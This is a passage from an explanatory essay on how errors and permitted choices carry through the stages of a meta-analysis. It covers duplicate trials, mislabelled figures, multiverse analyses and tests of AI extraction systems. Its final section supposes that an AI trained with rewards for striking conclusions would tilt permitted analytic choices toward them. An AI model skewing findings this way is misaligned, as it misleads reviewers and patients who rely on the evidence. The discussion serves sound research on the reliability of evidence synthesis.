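Pollo and colleagues defined a change in two ways, as a shift in whether the pooled effect was positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, and as a statistically significant difference between the old and new estimates.

| Comparison | Changed relative to zero | Significantly different estimate |
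|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, and the same data pooled again | 6 of 39 | 4 of 39 |
| Original data, and data with corrections and missing results added | 5 of 41 | 4 of 41 |
| The same, using only the studies they re-extracted | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The first row concerns only the pooling, since nobody had altered the data. Some of those differences probably come from Pollo and colleagues' statistical choices, such as how they allowed for related species. No pooled effect moved by as much as 0.2.

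The second row understates the effect of the corrections because most meta-analyses drew on many studies that the researchers did not recheck. One used 197 studies, of which they rechecked 15, so even large corrections could barely have changed its result. In the third row, which removes this dilution, the rates of change rise to 20% and 27%. But the 15 meta-analyses are a small sample, and the new data combine corrected numbers with results and studies that the original teams had missed. Pollo and colleagues fitted intermediate models that separate these, but they discuss only the first and last models, so their figures are best read as the combined effect of wrong and missing data.

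Pollo and colleagues concluded that the meta-analyses were fairly reliable and that the original interpretations stood, but added that this depends on how much accuracy one expects. Their conclusion is fair given the sizes of the changes. One meta-analysis counted as changed because the lower end of its interval went from -0.01 to just above zero, while its pooled effect stayed near 0.2. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with the third row if a reader only wants to know whether an effect exists, which Pollo and colleagues say is how biologists usually read these results. They also noted that members of their own team had written some of the meta-analyses, and that they could not rule out unconscious bias in handling them.

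Individual cases can be much worse than these averages. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* reanalyses a meta-analysis that had calculated its standardized effects inconsistently and counted one placebo group twice. After correction, the pooled effect was far smaller and no longer statistically significant. People write up cases like this because the errors changed the answer, so this one doesn't show how often that happens.

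### Which errors cancel

Random errors cancel out better when a review has more trials. Suppose a fifth of the trials contain an independent error with a typical size of 0.3, and all the trials have equal weight. With 20 trials, the typical shift in the pooled estimate is 0.03, and with 100 trials it is 0.013. The errors that Maassen and colleagues found seem to be random in direction, since their recalculated effect sizes were larger than the published ones in 162 cases and smaller in 165.

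If a fifth of trials have an error of 0.3, all in the same direction, the estimate shifts by 0.06, however many trials there are. An extractor who habitually takes the most favourable of several results would cause this kind of shift, as would a wrong formula in one column of a spreadsheet.

Reversed signs belong with the second kind, even when they occur at random. Pollo and colleagues found many published effect sizes with roughly the right magnitude but the wrong sign. If the real effects mostly point the same way, each reversal moves the average towards zero, so the errors don't cancel out. When 5% of the weight has the wrong sign, the pooled effect shrinks by about 10%. In the heart-drug review, swapping the groups in any of the five trials makes the drug look less effective. Pollo and colleagues found that the reversals had not strongly affected the overall averages, but they were more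 worried about analyses of subsets, where each study carries more weight.

Errors that cancel out in the average still make the trials disagree more, which should widen a random-effects interval. Maassen and colleagues therefore expected their corrections to narrow the intervals, but the corrections narrowed 15 and widened 18. They thought the many ambiguous effect sizes might be responsible. In two meta-analyses, the corrections changed whether the disagreement between studies was statistically significant, so a review can have a sound average and still be wrong about whether the effect varies.

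Averaging reduces the effect of errors least when one error dominates, as happens when a standard error is far too small or a review has only a few trials. In 2009 Tendal and colleagues had several people extract standardized mean differences from the same 45 trials, which belonged to 10 meta-analyses. According to Mathes and colleagues, two extractors came within 0.1 of each other on 53% of the trials but on only 31% of the pooled estimates. Some disagreements did cancel, since the second figure would have been about 6% if agreement on a pooled estimate had required agreement on every trial in it. But each meta-analysis had only four or five trials to average over. Many of the disagreements were also about which result to use, rather than mistakes.

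### Why the fields differ

The medical results look worse than those from psychology and biology, partly because the researchers counted differently. Gøtzsche and colleagues' 70% is a percentage of only the faulty meta-analyses. Pooled estimates changed in at least 26% of all the meta-analyses in their sample, compared with 27% in Maassen and colleagues'. The thresholds still differ, because the psychology study counted changes half as large.

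The effect of an error also depends on how many studies the meta-analysis includes. Maassen and colleagues accepted only meta-analyses with at least ten studies, and many in ecology have far more. Medical meta-analyses are often smaller, with a median of six trials in Ewald and colleagues' sample, so a study with an error has a larger share of the weight.

Some measures are also easier to get wrong than others. In the psychology sample, 57% of standardized mean differences could not be reproduced, compared with 33% of correlations. An extractor can often copy a correlation straight from the paper, but has to calculate a standardized mean difference from two averages and a standard deviation.

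Errors in counts of events change the result less. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013), Carroll and colleagues compared three reviews of hip replacement that had used the same eight studies, taking their own review as the standard. Mathes and colleagues report that the other two reviews differed from it in 8% to 42% of the data, depending on the outcome and the kind of error, but that their pooled risk ratios differed from its ratios by no more than 0.05. For one outcome, the three reviews gave 0.85, 0.87 and 0.80.

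One reason may be that software calculates the standard error of a risk ratio from the same four counts as the ratio itself, so nobody has to copy it and risk making a mistake. Suppose a trial had 12 heart attacks among 100 treated patients and 20 among 100 untreated patients, and an extractor recorded the 12 as 21. The drug's benefit would disappear from that trial, but the trial's weight would rise by only about 50%. A single slip of this kind would not give the trial a hundred times its proper weight.

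Researchers also differ in what they count as a changed result. In 2005, Jones and colleagues checked the data in a group of Cochrane reviews and reported that every error they found altered the summary results but none affected the conclusions. Mathes and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues gave no figures to support this. Whether a conclusion changes also depends on how close the correct interval was to zero. The heart-drug review's interval was only 0.025 from zero, so a small error could change its conclusion more easily than that of a review that found a large effect.

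### Numbers extracted by AI

*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that when AI systems omit or invent figures during extraction, the errors may pass unnoticed into the pooled result. Two studies from 2026 measure extraction accuracy and also examine how the errors change results calculated from the extracted data.

*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce a published analysis of intercropping, the practice of growing two crops in the same field. The published analysis examined whether two crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. It measured efficiency with a ratio that compares each crop's yield in the mixture with its yield alone, and fitted a line to show how this ratio rises as the overlap falls. Lu and colleagues had six openly available AI models extract the data from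 90 of the original papers in three ways, then fitted the same line to each set of results.

The extraction was poor. The best of the three methods averaged 0.577 across the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and completeness. Most combinations of model and method still correctly found that less overlap goes with greater efficiency, but they did not estimate the size of the relationship accurately.

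Random errors in the overlap figures tend to flatten the slope, and unlike with an average, collecting more papers does not correct this. If the errors vary as much as the true figures do, the expected slope is half what it should be. Missing data also affected these results. Between 41 and 86 of the 90 papers yielded records, depending on the model and method, and Lu and colleagues had to drop records that lacked either measure. Most of the AI extractions would have been good enough for a reader who wants to know whether staggering the crops helps, but they would have misled a farmer who needs the size of the effect to decide whether the gain would cover the extra work.

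Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, are more pessimistic. They tested two language models on papers from five fields, starting with single facts, such as a study's country, and working up to complete records that link two variables, a statistical method and an effect size. The models did moderately well on single facts but almost never produced a correct complete record. Tan and D'Souza also report that combining the models' output into statistics about whole collections of papers amplified even minor extraction errors.

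Maassen and colleagues found the opposite when they pooled psychologists' mistakes. The kinds of error may explain the difference. Tan and D'Souza list failures that include swapping the roles of two variables, attaching a number to the wrong analysis, and merging several results into one where a paper reports many close together. These are not small random deviations from the right value. Merging removes results from the data, mainly from the papers that report the most. If a team uses one model for every paper, any systematic error the model makes will also recur throughout the table, and adding more trials will not average it out.

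## Errors that arise between stages

The third premise is that each stage's output keeps its meaning when it becomes the next stage's input. This premise fails when there is a hand-off error, in which two successive stages pass their own checks but the second treats the first's output as something it isn't. For example, a system can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong analysis. A checker who looks the number up in the paper will find it there and miss the error.

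Stage checks could catch any hand-off error if the specifications were strict enough. If the screeners' specification had required one entry per trial, a list with two reports of trial A would have failed its check, and teams do fix such errors by tightening the specification. But nobody can tell from the screening alone that the specification needs this clause, because the need comes from what the statistician will later assume. As with Hoare's programs, someone has to compare what one stage guarantees with what the next one requires.

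### What has to stay attached to a number

A statistician can use a figure like "68 deaths among 177 patients" only with its full label: the trial, comparison, patients, outcome, time point and method of analysis. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, the Cochrane handbook's chapter on extraction, also tell reviewers to record whether a high score on a scale is good or bad. If that detail gets lost, reviewers can count a benefit as a harm when they average the results.

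A review team can easily lose track of which reports belong to which trial, because a search finds reports while a meta-analysis averages the results of trials. One trial can produce several journal articles, a conference abstract and a registry entry, and one report can describe several trials. Li and colleagues warn that reports of the same trial may not cite each other, may share no authors and may disagree about the design or the results. They suggest comparing registration numbers, sponsors, locations, doses, dates and numbers of participants, and writing to the investigators if doubt remains. Sometimes the team can't tell that two reports describe the same trial until extraction has started, after screening is finished.

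### The same patients counted twice

In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) collected 84 published reports of randomised trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. Nine of the trials accounted for 23 of the reports. The 14 extra reports repeated data from 3,335 patients, 28% of the 11,980 who had apparently received the drug, and none clearly referred to the original.

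The duplicates were hard to recognise. Four pairs of reports on the same trial had no author in common. Some duplicates reported a different number of patients from the original, and others combined the data of two trials. The manufacturer's list of studies did not distinguish originals from duplicates. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed most cases by writing to the investigators, but nobody replied about two trials, so for those they relied on the results being identical.

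They measured the effect of a 4 mg injection against placebo, the most duplicated comparison, using the number needed to treat. This is how many patients must receive the drug for one more to avoid vomiting than would on placebo, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

| Reports pooled | Number of reports | Number needed to treat (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials published once | 16 | 9.5 (6.9 to 15) |
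| Originals of the duplicated trials | 3 | 3.9 (3.3 to 4.8) |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 (5.3 to 7.9) |
| All originals and duplicates | 25 | 4.9 (4.4 to 5.6) |

Tramèr and colleagues call the change from 6.4 to 4.9 an overestimate of 23%. With the duplicates included, the drug appears to spare about 20 patients in every 100 instead of 16. The duplicates changed the estimate because the trials they repeated had shown a larger benefit than the others. If investigators had republished trials regardless of their results, the duplicates would have made the evidence look more precise without consistently making the drug look better.

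Checks on the separate stages could easily miss this, because each of the 25 reports described an eligible randomised trial and an extractor could have copied all the numbers in them correctly.

In the heart-drug review, counting trial A twice moves the pooled log risk ratio from -0.161 to -0.186 and makes the interval 5% narrower. Counting trial C twice hardly changes the estimate, because its result is close to the average, but makes the interval 18% narrower. In a common-effect model, a duplicate always narrows the interval and so makes the conclusion look more certain, whereas leaving out a trial always widens it, so the reader can at least see that there is less evidence.

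Under a random-effects model, duplicates can leave the interval about as wide as before or even widen it, since repeating an unusual result can make the trials appear to disagree more. In the ondansetron analysis, the interval around the number needed to treat narrowed, but the random-effects interval for the drug's relative benefit barely changed in width. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* gives an example in which duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 and more than tripled the width of its interval.

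The Korean study also suggests that the ondansetron literature was an extreme case. It found duplicates in 6.9% of meta-analyses by Korean authors, but only 6 instances among the 1,194 articles those meta-analyses used. These figures include only recognised duplicates, and the researchers, like the original reviewers, could have missed hidden ones.

Teams can also count patients twice even when nothing is wrong with the publications. In *Overstating the evidence*, Senn (2009) found several examples in leading medical journals. One meta-analysis of drugs for lung disease included one trial twice, once by itself and once in a report that pooled it with another trial. Another meta-analysis, on antibiotics for ear infections, used a trial with three groups: 178 and 189 children on two different long courses, and 197 on a short course. It listed this as two trials, of 375 (178 + 197) and 386 (189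 + 197) patients. Each total is correct for its own comparison, but both include the same 197 children.

Senn noticed that the most popular quality checklist for meta-analyses would not have helped, because none of its ten questions mentioned double counting. Most concerned the search and the choice of studies. Cochrane now requires its reviewers to link multiple reports of the same trial. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* argues that the current reporting standard for systematic reviews helps readers spot overlapping studies only indirectly, and that more specific guidance may be needed.

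### Correct numbers under the wrong label

Cruz and colleagues observe that developers design and evaluate most AI review systems stage by stage, even though errors spread from one stage to the next. In the study that introduced MetaRigor, Xie and colleagues instead traced individual results through the output of several systems. They compared MetaRigor with Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe and with two general-purpose coding agents, Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI.

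One of their test cases was *Endovascular thrombectomy in acute stroke with a large ischemic core* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a published review by human researchers. It pooled six trials of a procedure in which doctors thread a catheter up to the brain to remove a clot. One outcome was death from any cause within 90 days. The report of one trial, SELECT2, gives deaths both in hospital and by 90 days, and OpenHands CLI entered the hospital deaths as the 90-day figure.

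| SELECT2 result | Deaths with the procedure | Deaths with medical care alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital (entered by OpenHands CLI) | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) | 0.93 |
| By 90 days (required by the protocol) | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) | 0.93 |

All four numbers that OpenHands CLI entered are in the trial report, but the system wrongly put them under a heading for 90-day deaths, and the error remained in its final supplementary table. A reader of that table would think that about a quarter of these patients had died by 90 days, when the true share was about 40%.

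The effect on the pooled result would be small. The two risk ratios are almost the same, and the main change is that the trial's weight in a common-effect average falls by about half, because there were fewer deaths in hospital. When Lin and colleagues left out SELECT2 altogether, their pooled risk ratio for death moved only from 0.86 to 0.84. The small effect is partly luck. An operation that kills some patients early but saves more later could look harmful in hospital and beneficial at 90 days, and the same mislabelling would then reverse the trial's result.

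A different error came from meta-pipe. In the RESCUE-Japan LIMIT trial, 36 patients who had the procedure were dead or needed constant care at 90 days, but meta-pipe recorded 58. Comparing the entry with the trial report would reveal this extraction error, but checking the arithmetic would not, because the statistical calculations and the inputs for the written report both used 58. In the published review, this outcome occurred in 407 of 940 patients who had the procedure and 538 of 930 who did not. Adding 22 events to the first group raises the ratio of the two risks from 0.75 to 0.79, so the benefit looks about a sixth smaller.

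Missing results can also affect later stages. Codex CLI extracted data on having no disability at 90 days from only one of the six trials. With nothing to assess for the other five, it could not pool the results in the later stages and did not produce a complete rating of certainty. Lin and colleagues had found that patients were 2.6 times as likely to have no disability after the procedure, and they rated the certainty of this evidence as high. A missing result is easier to notice than a mislabelled number, but a reader who saw only Codex CLI's output would have missed one of the review's clearest findings.

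A later stage can also discard a correct result from an earlier one. Xie and colleagues ran a version of MetaRigor without its written task rules and examined how it rated the certainty of the evidence. The model used a calculator once on each of eight reviews. Each time, it entered the right inputs and the calculator returned the right rating. In four cases, the model then wrote a different, incorrect rating in its final answer. In one of these, it changed a weakness from serious to non-serious because the confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect, ignoring a second criterion about the amount of data.

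Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the run lacked rules that the full system has. Still, the finding weakens one of Lin and Yeh's reasons for thinking that errors compound less than simple multiplication suggests. They pointed out that ordinary software does the statistics, but the report can still misstate a correct result if a language model writes it down.

### Scores for the stages and for the whole

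Xie and colleagues also ran all four systems on seven reviews, passing each stage's actual output to the next, and compared the results with a reference set of 2,133 facts. The scores below combine the share of a system's stated facts that were correct with the share of the reference facts it stated correctly.

| Part of the output | MetaRigor | Codex CLI | OpenHands CLI | meta-pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
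| Extracted data | 87% | 86% | 82% | 52% |
| Risk of bias | 64% | 57% | 20% | 34% |
| Certainty of the evidence | 64% | 40% | 42% | 63% |
| Written report | 92% | 48% | 46% | 74% |
| All facts together | 77% | 67% | 52% | 48% |

The bottom row pools facts from all four parts, so it does not measure the chance that a review reaches the right conclusion. MetaRigor stated 1,539 of the 2,133 facts correctly and made 325 wrong statements, with at least 8 in each of the seven reviews. Its conclusions may still often have been right, since many of these facts, such as a single answer in a risk-of-bias assessment, would not change a pooled estimate.

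The scores also don't show how much was lost between stages. Codex CLI extracted data about as well as MetaRigor, yet its written reports scored half as high. Much of the gap could come from the writing itself rather than the hand-offs. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues gave the systems identical, fixed inputs for the writing stage, and human judges still gave Codex CLI's reports 57 points out of 100 and MetaRigor's 86. The meta-pipe scores also need caution because Xie and colleagues ran meta-pipe on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whereas Lin and Yeh had built it around Claude and had not tested it with other models.

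Xie and colleagues call this an end-to-end evaluation, but it starts after screening. If each system had done its own screening, they would have ended up with different sets of trials, and no single set of reference facts would have suited them all. It would also have been hard to tell whether a missing fact was due to a lost trial or a later mistake. Starting after screening made the comparison fairer, but it excluded the hand-off at which double counting begins. Xie and colleagues tested that hand-off separately on five reviews, where MetaRigor assembled the complete set of reports for 22 of 25 trials. The 77% is therefore the score when a system starts with the right trials, and a full run would probably do worse.

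### Valid links to wrong entries

Many AI tools now attach a source to each statement so that a person can check it. MetaRigor requires every extracted number to have a link to a permitted document, with the location and the text found there. If any number in a result lacks a valid link, the software rejects the whole result.

Every number left after this filter has a valid link by construction. Xie and colleagues' percentages imply that 199 complete results remained, of which 170 matched the reference. The other 29, about one in seven, were wrong although all their links worked. Before the filter there were 209 results, 174 of them correct, so the filter removed only 6 of the 35 wrong results, along with 4 correct ones.

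The filter tests only whether a link leads to a real passage in a permitted source, so it can pass a link to a passage that does not support the entry. A link from the SELECT2 entry to the trial's table of hospital deaths would have been valid, and a person who followed it to compare the digits would have found that they matched. To find the error, the person would have had to compare the heading in the trial report with the heading in the review.

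A system can find better sources and still make worse judgements. When Xie and colleagues gave the language model some of the work that MetaRigor's programmed rules had done, the system recovered slightly more of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence about bias (53% instead of 51%), but its overall ratings of bias agreed with the reference only 19% of the time, down from 63%. They therefore treat their measures of sourcing as a complement to accuracy, not a substitute for it.

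The SELECT2 error could also pass a standard human check. Cochrane requires reviewers to compare the size and direction of each effect in the review with those in the original study, which helps catch swapped groups or a misplaced decimal point. But the risk ratio for SELECT2 is 0.93 at both time points, so reviewers who compared only the effects would see no discrepancy, even if they checked against the correct 90-day result.

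### Carrying an identity with each result

The obvious remedy is to store each number with its label. MetaRigor gathers all the reports of each trial into one packet, then builds a grid with a row for each trial and a column for each result the protocol requires. A number can enter a cell only if the model classifies its whole label as a match. Otherwise the model must mark the number as a mismatch or unresolved. Later stages refer to the cell, so the assessment of bias and the pooled estimate should concern the same result.

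On SELECT2, MetaRigor chose the correct figure for 90-day deaths. The broader evidence for the approach is encouraging but indirect. Removing the written task rules, which specify what the model is judging and which facts it may use, lowered the extraction score from 86% to 82% and agreement on bias from 71% to 49%. Those rules preserve labels, but they also do other things, such as forbidding the model to fill gaps from memory, so the drop does not isolate the value of preserving labels. The same researchers built the system, chose the cases and ran the comparison.

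Caution about labels can leave gaps. When Xie and colleagues repeated the extraction test with a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the share of MetaRigor's complete results that were correct rose from 85% to 93%, but the share of reference results that it delivered correctly fell from 87% to 69%. The model was probably responsible, because Codex CLI, OpenHands CLI and meta-pipe changed in the same direction, although a fifth system, Manalyzer, got slightly worse on both measures. Fewer false entries is a gain, but gaps in extraction can prevent pooling later, as Codex CLI's missing trials showed, so someone has to resolve the cells that the system leaves open.

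The judgement that assigns an identity can also be wrong. If a system takes a disguised duplicate for a separate trial, it will give the report its own row, and the mistake will persist to the end of the review. Any system that worked only from the published text would have had difficulty recognising the ondansetron duplicates with new authors and altered patient numbers, since Tramèr and colleagues had to write to the investigators to be sure.

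A review can identify every trial correctly and still count some patients more than once. The two comparisons in the ear-infection trial, for example, were distinct but shared a control group. The problem is larger in observational research because many separate studies use the same hospital databases. Hussein, Nevill and colleagues (2022), in *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health*, warn that a review can then count both people and databases more than once. To identify the patients as well as the study, they suggest recording each study's database, hospital, region, period and type of patient. They also suggest using an analysis method that allows for the overlap.

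People can also inspect the work as it passes between stages. Lin and Yeh describe the human approvals in meta-pipe as ways to build trust, not as proven improvements in quality. Approving a tidy extraction table only repeats the stage check. To test the hand-offs, an auditor could trace a number from the final report back to the trial report and compare its full label at both ends. In the heart-drug review, the auditor would trace five results. The auditor would then compare the five trials' registration numbers, hospitals and recruitment dates, because a duplicate would still match its own report.

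## Stages that allow more than one correct answer

Two teams can follow the same protocol without a mistake, label every number fully, and still reach different conclusions. Suppose the protocol for the heart-drug review specifies "heart attacks during follow-up", and a trial report contains one figure for the first year and another for five years. A team can extract either figure and still follow the protocol. A checker who looks the number up will find it in the report under the right heading and have no grounds to reject it.

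A specification has latitude when more than one output satisfies it. The fourth premise is that the latitude in a review is too small to affect its conclusion. If this premise is false, passing every check shows only that the team reached one of the conclusions the specifications allow.

### Where protocols leave room

When screening allows more than one correct decision, it is usually because the inclusion criteria are vague. If a criterion is "adults at high risk of heart disease", reviewers could correctly include or exclude a trial of people with slightly raised blood pressure.

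Extraction offers more options. *An empirical investigation of the potential impact of selective inclusion of results* lists several ways one trial can supply more than one eligible result. A trial may use several measuring instruments, time points or treatment groups. It may report final scores or changes from the start, with or without adjustment for differences between the groups, and for all patients or only those who kept to the treatment.

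The number of options grows quickly. In *Caveat emptor*, Li, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2018) examined 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and found 119 differently defined outcomes for pain intensity at about eight weeks alone. Different ways of choosing which patients to count and of handling missing data raised the total to 287 results. By their count, a team could combine the available definitions into 34 trillion meta-analyses. When they pooled the largest estimates from each trial and, separately, the smallest, the two confidence intervals did not overlap. Most teams would have fewer options, because Li and colleagues used 74 reports and six databases of individual patients' data, while many reviewers see only the journal articles.

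At the pooling stage, a protocol may allow more than one statistical model, or leave the team to decide whether the trials are similar enough to pool. Two careful assessors can also rate the same trial's risk of bias differently, and the rating affects the estimate if the protocol excludes trials at high risk. They can disagree about certainty too. The heart-drug interval runs from a 26% to a 2% reduction in risk, and one assessor might lower the certainty for imprecision where another would not.

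### Different results from the same trial reports

Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues (2011), in *Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses*, measured how much the choice among eligible results can change a pooled estimate. They took 19 meta-analyses of standardized mean differences from Cochrane reviews, covering 83 trials. Two researchers independently extracted every result that each review's protocol would have allowed. A computer then picked one eligible result per trial at random, pooled the selected results, and repeated this 10,000 times for each meta-analysis. The spread for each meta-analysis is the difference between its highest and lowest pooled estimates.

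| Source of choice | Trials offering a choice | Median spread in pooled estimate | Range of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment or control groups | 29% | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Time points | 36% | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.82 |
| Measurement scales | 35% | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.45 |
| Any of these | 66% | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.91 |

A spread of 0.40 is twice the size of a small effect. In a review of drugs for treatment-resistant anxiety disorders, the choice of time point alone could change the pooled estimate from 0.76 in favour of the drugs to 0.05 against them. One trial in that review found an effect of 0.44 against the drug after one week and 0.92 in its favour after six weeks.

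The protocols did little to prevent this. None specified which scale to prefer when a trial used several. Eight addressed time points, but only one in enough detail to determine which to use.

These figures probably exaggerate how far two real teams would differ. The spread compares the extremes of 10,000 random selections, and most selections fall well inside it. Tendal and colleagues also gave every eligible result an equal chance of being selected, whereas specialists often share unwritten rules, such as preferring a well-known depression scale, and few psychiatrists would judge a drug by its first week. The figures could also understate the difference, because the simulation covered only three sources of choice and only published results.

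### Every defensible meta-analysis at once

Tendal and colleagues varied which results were taken from each trial. A multiverse meta-analysis varies which trials are pooled and how, by running every combination that the researchers consider defensible. Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, with 415 randomised trials and 71,454 participants.

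Plessen and colleagues sorted the trials by type of patient, type and format of therapy, control group, method of diagnosis and risk of bias. They then applied six statistical methods to the possible combinations, leaving out those with only a few trials, and produced 4,281 meta-analyses. The average effect was a standardized mean difference of 0.56 in favour of therapy. The middle half of the estimates lay between 0.42 and 0.71, but the full range was -0.66 to 2.51. In 90% of the meta-analyses, the estimate exceeded 0.24, which they took as the smallest effect that matters to patients.

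| Decision | One option, with average effect | Another option, with average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | Three-level model: 0.66 | PET-PEESE: 0.18 |
| Risk of bias | Exclude only high-risk trials: 0.61 | Keep only low-risk trials: 0.45 |
| Control group | Waiting list: 0.66 | Usual care: 0.52 |
| Patients | Students: 0.82 | Adults in general: 0.51 |

The full range overstates how much freedom any one review has, because many of the combinations answer different questions. For example, therapy may really help students more than other adults, and a protocol about students would settle which trials to use. Reviewers have more freedom in choosing a statistical method, since two teams with the same question and the same trials could defend different methods.

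The choice of meta-analysis method also mattered more than any other decision. A three-level model allows for several results from one trial. PET-PEESE is meant to correct for the tendency of small trials to report larger effects, which can arise when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. It fits a line relating the trials' results to their standard errors and uses the line to estimate what a perfectly precise trial would find. The confidence interval included zero in 408 (69%) of the 591 meta-analyses that used PET-PEESE, but in only 8% of those that used the other five methods.

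Plessen and colleagues caution that PET-PEESE may correct too much, especially when there are few trials or their results vary widely, as they did here. One team could therefore reasonably reject the method and another insist on it, since there are good reasons to suspect that some unfavourable trials are missing.

The researchers conclude that the debate over whether psychotherapy for depression works can now end. The multiverse gives good support to the claim that these trials favour therapy, but the 90% is not the probability that therapy has a worthwhile effect. The 4,281 meta-analyses reuse the same trials, so they are far from independent. The percentage also depends on which methods the researchers included. If three of the six methods had corrected as strongly as PET-PEESE did, the share above 0.24 would have been lower, even with the same evidence.

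### Two reviews of one question

In March 2014, two teams published reviews a week apart on how to protect children from tobacco smoke. Baxi led one, a Cochrane review. Rosen led the other, and Suhami, a librarian, ran its search. Rosen and Suhami compared the two reviews in *The art and science of study identification* (2016). The abstracts stated almost identical aims, but the Cochrane review included 57 studies and Rosen's included 30. Only 26 studies appeared in both, and 35 appeared in just one.

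Most of these differences came from permitted decisions. Nine of the 35 studies fell outside the other review's scope, for example because Rosen's team considered children only up to age 6 and the Cochrane team went up to 12. Eight did not measure the outcomes that Rosen's team wanted, and six reported too little for the team to pool. The search missed seven, for reasons such as how a database had labelled them. In two cases, the teams read the same criterion differently. One was a trial that compared two active programmes. Rosen's team excluded it because neither group was clearly the control, while the Cochrane team kept it under the same rule about study design.

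The teams also reached different conclusions. The Cochrane team judged the studies too varied to pool. It instead counted how many had found a statistically significant benefit, 14 of 57, and concluded that the programmes' effectiveness "has not been clearly demonstrated". Rosen's team pooled its studies and found that parents in the programmes were 12% more likely to report protecting their children from smoke. It called the programmes moderately beneficial, although biological measures of the children's exposure showed no significant improvement.

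Rosen and Suhami attribute the disagreement mainly to how the reviews summarized the studies, because adding the omitted studies made little difference. Only one of the studies that Rosen's search missed might have qualified for the meta-analysis, and including it raised the benefit from 12% to 13%. Adding four studies to the Cochrane count changed it from 14 of 57 (25%) to 16 of 61 (26%).

Arithmetic supports their explanation. Only one in five of the heart-drug trials had a significant result, although the pooled interval excludes zero. If every anti-smoking programme had a small benefit and each study had a one-in-four chance of detecting it, about 14 of 57 studies would be significant. If no programme had any effect, chance alone would produce only one or two significant benefits. Fourteen significant results could therefore be evidence that the programmes work, provided that researchers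 did not selectively report favourable results.

Rosen and Suhami's explanation is plausible, but their comparison does not fully separate the effect of the summary method from that of scope, because they did not pool the Cochrane team's studies or count the significant results in Rosen's. They also had a stake in the comparison, having worked on one of the reviews.

A reader would not have learned of the disagreement from a standard quality check. On AMSTAR, an 11-point checklist for systematic reviews, the Cochrane review scored 11 and Rosen's 9. Rosen's review lost points for having no published protocol and for not searching unpublished sources, neither of which concerned the method of summary.

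### Choices that lean one way

How much harm the permitted choices do depends on whether they are related. Suppose the heart-drug review involves ten such choices, each of which moves the log risk ratio up or down by 0.02. If the choices are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the typical combined shift is √10 × 0.02, or about 0.06. If all ten favour the drug, the shift is 10 × 0.02, or 0.20. The review would then report that the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 30% instead of 15%.

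Latitude is undirected in the first case and directed in the second. Even undirected latitude can change the conclusion of a review as fragile as this one, since a shift of 0.06 towards zero would make its interval include no effect. But the total shift grows only with the square root of the number of choices when latitude is undirected, and in proportion to that number when it is directed. With 40 choices of the same size, the total would be about 0.13 if undirected and 0.80 if directed.

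Every stage passes its check in both cases, because each choice is within the rules. If each choice were equally likely to favour the drug or not, all ten would favour it in only about one review in 1,000, so the pattern would be suspicious. To notice it, a checker would need to know what the alternatives were and what result each would have given. Checking only whether the chosen output is permitted does not provide this information.

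### Whether reviewers' choices lean

Knowing the results could bias an extractor who doesn't intend to deceive. An extractor who expects the drug to work may accept a favourable figure at once but look for a better time point when a figure is unfavourable. Each switch might have a good reason, but the extractor looks for reasons only when the first figure is unfavourable.

Two studies tested whether reviewers favour results in one direction when a trial offers several eligible ones. *Investigation of bias in meta-analyses due to selective inclusion* (Page, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) examined reviews of treatments for arthritis, depression and anxiety. *Investigation of bias due to selective inclusion of study effect estimates* (Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to reviews of diet and health.

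Both teams ranked each trial's eligible results by how favourable they were and recorded the position of the one the published review had chosen, from 0 for the least favourable to 1 for the most. They averaged these positions, giving more weight to trials with more results to choose from. If reviewers chose without regard to the results, the expected average would be 0.5.

| | Arthritis, depression and anxiety | Diet and health |
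|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 31 | 39 |
| Average position of the chosen result (95% interval) | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.63) | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.55) |
| Median spread between possible pooled estimates | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Average difference from an undirected choice | -0.004 | 0.002 |

Combining the two studies gives an average position of 0.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.58. This is fairly good evidence against a strong general lean in this kind of choice. The effect on the pooled estimates was negligible, partly because the possible estimates were so close together that even a reviewer trying to shift the result could usually have moved it only slightly.

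The spreads are much narrower than the 0.40 that Tendal and colleagues found. One reason may be how Page and colleagues defined an eligible result. For the 19 of their 31 reviews that had no protocol, they relied on the published review's own description of the outcome. If it named one depression scale, they extracted only results on that scale, so they would not have detected a team that had chosen the scale because of its results. They also did not test the choice of studies, statistical model or bias ratings. Individual reviews can also differ from the average. In one diet review, the published estimate was 0.59 more favourable than the median of its alternatives, although the team may have had a sound reason for the choice.

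### Rewards and AI systems

The argument that an AI system's choices could be biased toward certain conclusions is based on incentives. The two tests above do not test it directly because they examined reviews by people. If a developer trains a system to write reviews and gives higher scores to striking conclusions, perhaps because raters find them more useful, the system becomes more likely to repeat permitted choices that make its conclusions more striking. This can happen even if the system does not represent striking conclusions as a goal.

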